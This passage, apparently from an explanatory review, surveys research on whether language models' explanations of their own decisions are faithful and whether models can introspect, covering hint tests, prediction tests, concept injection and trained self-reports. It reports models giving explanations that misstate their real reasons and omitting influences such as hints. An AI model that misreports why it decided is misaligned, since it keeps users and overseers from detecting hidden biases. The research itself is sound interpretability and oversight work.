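Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men again, so it could hardly have been acting on that principle alone. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Explanations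 helped least on these dilemmas, with an average normalized gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes.

When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, though one might expect race and sex to matter most, since developers train models not to discriminate. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, and are not hiding a bias. They add that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to models that have one.

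These are better grounds for trusting a model's explanations than the hint experiments, because the cases were ordinary and not designed to mislead it. But an explanation can improve predictions without naming every important cause. If the screening model's explanation truthfully mentions experience but not age, it will help the colleague predict how the model treats people with more or less experience, but not how being 58 affects an applicant's result. To find that out, she has to look at the pairs in which age changed.

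Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which is relevant to whether a model has inside knowledge of its decisions. They propose their test partly as a replacement for the hint test, which they expect to stop working as models learn to ignore crude hints. The models in Young's experiments still switched to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of trials.

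### Do the tests suit models' explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing tests are unsuitable for explanations language models give of themselves. Researchers designed many of these tests for simpler programs. A typical test removes the words an explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes.

They object first that a model may give different answers to the same input, so a single run proves little. It may also respond to changes that a person would consider trivial, such as a missing comma. Even asking for an explanation can alter the answer, much as students changed their opinions of jam when they analyzed their reasons. Finally, a model may not need the words that the researchers removed, since it can sometimes tell that a review is favorable even with every favorable word deleted.

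More careful experiments, with many runs and with irrelevant changes for comparison, can address the first objections. The last is harder to answer. If the model gives the same answer without the cited words, its explanation may have been false, or it may have had another sufficient basis for that answer. The same difficulty arises with the manager who would have rejected the applicant for either her age or her inexperience.

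These objections apply less to the prediction test, because it compares real records instead of damaged sentences and because Mayne and colleagues measured how much the models' answers varied. They also apply less to the hint test when it includes a suitable control.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether an explanation helps people make good decisions. They suggest treating it as an argument that a person can assess. A doctor, for instance, could use a model's case for and against a diagnosis without believing it shows how the model works. This is sensible when the question is about the patient. Likewise, if the colleague wants to know whether the applicant has enough experience, she can check the model's argument against the file. But the argument can't show whether the model discriminates against older people, and a good argument may make her less likely to ask.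 Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

If models often leave out what influenced them, developers could try rewarding them for including it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. For example, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because he wanted to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", the model might answer that he wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

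The researchers scored each model by how closely its mentions of an insertion correlated with the insertion's influence on its answer. A score of 1 means that the model mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the answer, and 0 means that its mentions are unrelated to the influence. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0, so it can't raise its score by mentioning every insertion, as it could with the disclosure rate.

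The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when the models explained their decisions, they still didn't mention that the word had influenced them, and they often wrote that it hadn't.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the explanations, rewarding a model when it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that had not. With inserted words, the scores rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With hints about what the user or a teacher believed, they reached 0.66 and 0.61. Insertions had changed the answer in half the test cases, so a score of 0.66 corresponds to getting roughly 83 cases in 100 right, compared with 50 for guessing. The scores reported for hints are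 identical to those for the yes-or-no task to three decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.

The models kept most of this ability on new sets of questions, but hardly any of it with a different kind of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer to hints. This is the most serious limitation for the colleague, because developers can train a model to disclose the influences they know how to insert, but she is worried about one that nobody planted, such as a date of birth that affects how the model reads a work history.

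The scores may also overstate how well the method works. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answers before training began, and did not update the record as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old record. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of mentioning the wrong thing but gives a reader less to check.

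The reward can also penalize a true explanation, because it relies on the counterfactual test, which a consideration can fail even if it was part of the motive. A screening model might count an applicant's age against her, even though her inexperience would have led it to reject her at any age. If it cited both reasons, this training would penalize it for mentioning her age.

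## Does an AI system have inside knowledge of its own decisions?

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's answers were slightly easier to predict with its own explanations than with other models' explanations of the same answers. So a model may know something about its decisions that outsiders don't. An accurate explanation alone wouldn't show this, because a model can be right about itself without inside knowledge.

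Suppose the screening model correctly tells the colleague that it gives experience a lot of weight. The answer may be a guess, since most employers care about experience. If the model has already rejected ten people with short work histories in the same conversation, it may have picked up the pattern from its own output, as the colleague could. Or it may be repeating a fact about itself that it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that, without inspecting its own structure, correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to.

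*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which later tests cast doubt on a model's apparent inside knowledge. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly state its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. But when other researchers told a model to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and after a "factual" sentence it generally reported a low one. A different model could also infer the temperature from the same text, and reflecting on itself gave the first model no advantage.

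A model has privileged access to a fact about itself only if it can report that fact more accurately than an equally informed outsider can. Nisbett and Wilson held people to a similar standard. Researchers can apply this standard more strictly to models, because they can give an outsider model the same text and training examples.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they showed a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They didn't let it write out any reasoning first.

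Models were poor at predicting their own behavior until the researchers fine-tuned them, which meant training each one further on 30,000 examples of that behavior. Each model then had to predict its answers to new kinds of question. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior didn't close the gap. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

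The researchers then trained GPT-4o to answer more like another company's model, without telling it how its answers had changed. When they asked it to predict its answers to questions it now answered differently, it predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7%. This is good evidence that it wasn't just remembering facts about itself from the earlier training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its answer by working out internally what it would say and then reading off the second character. This would explain why models couldn't predict features of longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favorable. A manager can do something similar if a colleague asks whether he would reject an applicant. He reads the file, notices that he is inclined to reject the applicant, and tells her so. He has privileged access to what he would decide,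 but he could have this access without knowing why he would decide it.

One of their experiments came closer to testing knowledge of causes. People can often get a model to change its answer by asking "Are you sure?", and the researchers trained models to predict when this would happen. Llama predicted its own changes correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama therefore had no advantage over an outsider in predicting whether the question would influence it.

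Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out another weakness. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so each might predict itself better than the other does simply because the other is so unlike it. They therefore tested 21 models, including some nearly identical ones that developers had trained in the same way from different random starting numbers.

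The researchers measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. They compared the probabilities it gave to two sentences that differed in a single respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and they asked it which sentence was better English. If a model had inside knowledge, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word.

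Part of their analysis tested whether a model predicted itself better than expected from its similarity to other models. This test may be too strict. If a model could read its own probabilities, its answers would also match the probabilities of other models to the extent that they resembled it, so its match with itself might not stand out. But each model's answers also agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model that could read its own probabilities should have done much better.

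Unlike Song and colleagues, Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, so the studies don't flatly contradict each other. Neither group asked models for the reasons behind a decision.

### Detecting a planted thought

Researchers can't check what a model says about its internal state unless they know what that state is. Lindsey got around this by inserting a known concept himself. He recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates, as it processed text in capital letters. He then subtracted its activations for a comparison text and used the difference as a pattern for the concept of capital letters. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, asked whether it noticed one, and then added the pattern to its activations.

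Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported noticing a thought before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. It couldn't have learned this from the conversation, which was the same whether or not Lindsey injected anything.

When Lindsey injected a concept at the best point in the computation and at the best strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) states that Lindsey's models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. If these rates hold and half of all trials contain an injection, a model that reports an injection is almost certainly right, but a model's denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

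Lindsey calls such a report introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and does not rely on the model inferring that state from its own earlier output. The model must also have registered that it is in the state before saying so. In his example, researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. Without having registered the state first, it may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural start, then write "love" because that has become the most likely word. Asking whether it notices anything unusual makes this less likely, since "love" doesn't answer the question. Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct proof that his models registered their states before reporting them. He also warns that they may have made up the rest of what they said, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

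Another of his experiments is closer to asking someone whether he meant to do something. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't belong. When he asked the model about it, it said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations earlier in the conversation, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model apparently checked its earlier internal state as well as the text.

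This check gave the model some protection against the mistake people made in the choice-blindness experiments, but Lindsey could defeat it by planting the right thought. The experiment is evidence about whether a model can tell that it intended an output, which is part of knowing its motive, but it doesn't show that the model can tell what the intention was for.

### What does the model detect?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this kind of detection works in models whose parameters are public, mainly Gemma3-27B. It reports that some parts of the model respond to an injection and suppress other parts that would make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts that work later in the computation. Naming is also less surprising than detection, because adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway.

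Training strongly affects what models report. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it made no false reports but missed most injections. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn in training to deny having thoughts. If so, the screening model's report that it noticed nothing may reflect its training more than what happened inside it.

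The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald (2026) argue that detection is "content-agnostic". According to the summary of their finding in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), models can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept. Suppose the applicant's age had an unusual effect on the screening model, and the model could report only that something unusual had happened. The colleague would have a reason to look further, but she wouldn't know that age was the cause.

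Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect even the injection itself. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something, so a model that answered "yes" could have been detecting only that its state was unusual. They added "gaslight" trials, in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models often said that these trials contained an injection, even when the instructions told them to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models might do better.

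They also reexamined experiments in which models were given sentences and learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Some of the sentences described right or wrong actions, such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her. In one version of the test, simple programs that saw only the input predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. In another version, the researchers scrambled the labels so that they were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label. The models had apparently learned to classify the sentences rather than to read their own activations.

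Singh and colleagues think privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large. It would have information that an outsider lacked, but they wouldn't say it was monitoring itself. They would also want evidence that the model represents its own state. That is a reasonable condition for a theory of introspection, but the colleague may not need it. A smoke alarm doesn't represent its own state either, and people rightly rely on it. She needs the model's report to depend on whatever drove its decision and to identify that cause.

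### Holding information without reporting it

Ferrara tested eight smaller models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and found no ability to detect changes to their computation. If their answers had been used to pick the altered run from a pair of one altered and one unaltered run, they would have been right 50.07% of the time, and chance is 50%. Yet in two of the models, a simple program trained on the activations classified runs as altered or unaltered with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The task was also possible for a model, since one that Ferrara fine-tuned for it did almost perfectly.

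One of the eight models gave the same answer every time but was less confident in it after an alteration. Going by its confidence would have identified the altered run 64.7% of the time. So a model's confidence may be informative even when its answer isn't, but this result comes from one model and one kind of question.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked this gap between the information a model contains and what it reports over the course of training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked which one. Early in training, a simple program reading the activations found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of its basic training, the program was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

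The result depended heavily on where the alteration was made. When it was made slightly later in the computation, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%. The program could also find the altered sentence more often than chance in an untrained model, whose parameters were still random. A strong alteration leaves traces that are easy to find, so a model could learn to report them without having any wider ability to examine itself.

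These studies should make the colleague careful about both "yes" and "no". The screening model's activations could show plainly that the applicant's age mattered, even if the model said it didn't. But finding the age in the activations wouldn't prove that it mattered, because a program can often recover information that the model never uses. Rubin and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

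### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Apart from the experiment with "bread", the injection studies show at most that a model can detect a change in its internal state and perhaps name a concept. They don't bear directly on motives, because the researchers didn't ask the models what had led them to a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models this question in *Self-Interpretability*. Their coauthor Adam Morris had led the studies of how accurately people report what mattered to them in choosing a home.

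The researchers invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five features, such as a condo's ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −80, he strongly preferred low ceilings. As in the standard model from Morris's studies, a character chose whichever option had the higher weighted total of its features.

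Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each of 100 characters. The examples showed which option the character chose but never how much weight the character gave each feature. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every character and calculated from these the weight it now gave each feature. In separate conversations, they told the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weight they gave each feature.

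Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer a small condo as a large one. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **The characters' random weights and the weights the fine-tuned model used** | 0.84 | 0.87 |
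| **The original model's reports and the weights the fine-tuned model used** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| **The fine-tuned model's reports and the weights it used** | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **The same, after training on accurate reports** | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the model would be right roughly two times in three about whether it treated a feature as good or bad, compared with half the time if it guessed. To train the models to report accurately, the researchers gave them the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the groups. After this training, the models would have been right about three times in four.

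Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no weights. A model had to decide which cereal Jean Valjean would like, for example. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation between the weights a model used and those it reported from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. So the training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. But common sense could have produced both the choice and the report, because a model that thinks a poor man would want cheap cereal will choose it for him and also say that price matters. The training might partly have taught the models how to express such ideas as numbers. To test these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask another model to guess the weights.

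### Did the training store the answer?

Plunkett and colleagues raise the main objection to their own first experiment. Fine-tuning a model to use certain weights in its choices may also have made it likely to report those weights without examining how it chooses. After seeing Macbeth choose one low-ceilinged condo after another, the model may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as a reader learns what a character in a novel likes, and could then state that fact.

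If so, a different model that had learned from the same 5,000 choices might report the weights just as well. The original GPT-4o had never seen any of the choices, so it was not an equally informed outsider. The study rules out guessing from common sense, but it doesn't establish privileged access. The two fine-tuned models probably ended up with slightly different weights, so researchers could check whether each model's reports match its own weights better than the other's.

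A stored fact could still be useful to the colleague, because it would usually be right. But if the screening model answered from a stored fact, it would be least reliable about the unusual decisions that people most want explained, just as a manager would be if he described his general policy.

### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose a way to tell whether a report is connected to the decision it describes. If a model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, the preference that drives its choices also makes its report accurate. If it stores the preference in two places, changing one copy might not change the other. They therefore looked inside models for computation that the two tasks share.

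The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of public models. The largest model learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences. Early in fine-tuning, the weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' weights but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported, so a model can act consistently on a preference and still describe it badly. The correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

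A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. As the model's reports became accurate, the information about its preferences moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of a model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. They tested this with a smaller model that chose well but reported its preferences inaccurately. When they limited fine-tuning to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. This is the most convincing part of the study, because they changed where the model could store its preferences and its reports changed too.

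They then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. A score of 1 would mean that the same parts contributed to both tasks in the same proportions. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49, so the preference probably took effect too late for the report to reflect it.

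If this method works elsewhere, researchers could judge whether to believe a model's account of itself without knowing the right account. This would help with real rejections, where nobody knows the right account. But all 32 accurate reporters were built on the same later version of the model, and all 32 inaccurate ones on the same earlier version, so the scores may partly reflect how long each version had trained. A score of 0.34 also means that much of the computation is still not shared between the two tasks.

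A more direct test is to change the internal cause and see whether the report changes too. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using much simpler states than preferences. They trained models to report individual internal numbers, such as how strongly one small unit had responded to a certain word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the number with another while the model was running, the reports often did not match the new number.

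Tang and colleagues call this "causal bypass". The model had learned to report the number from something else that normally went with it. A driver who states his speed by reading the speed-limit signs will usually be about right, but will give the same answer when he is speeding. To prevent this, the researchers also replaced the numbers at random during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. Its reports then followed the changes much better and were more accurate on kinds of text it had not seen in training, such as Bengali.

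These signals are far simpler than a motive, and no manager could report anything comparable about his own brain. But the same problem could affect the trained reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study and any training that rewards a model for giving correct reasons. A model that screens job applicants might learn to cite lack of experience because it usually goes with the model's rejections, and keep citing it when an applicant's age decided the outcome. To check, researchers could alter the model's internal representation of the applicant's age and see whether its stated reasons changed whenever its decision did.

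Training a model on such cases might make its reports about age more trustworthy, but it might not help with anything else. Tang and colleagues found that their models couldn't report on internal units or layers left out of the training. Training models to mention inserted words and hints had a similar limit.
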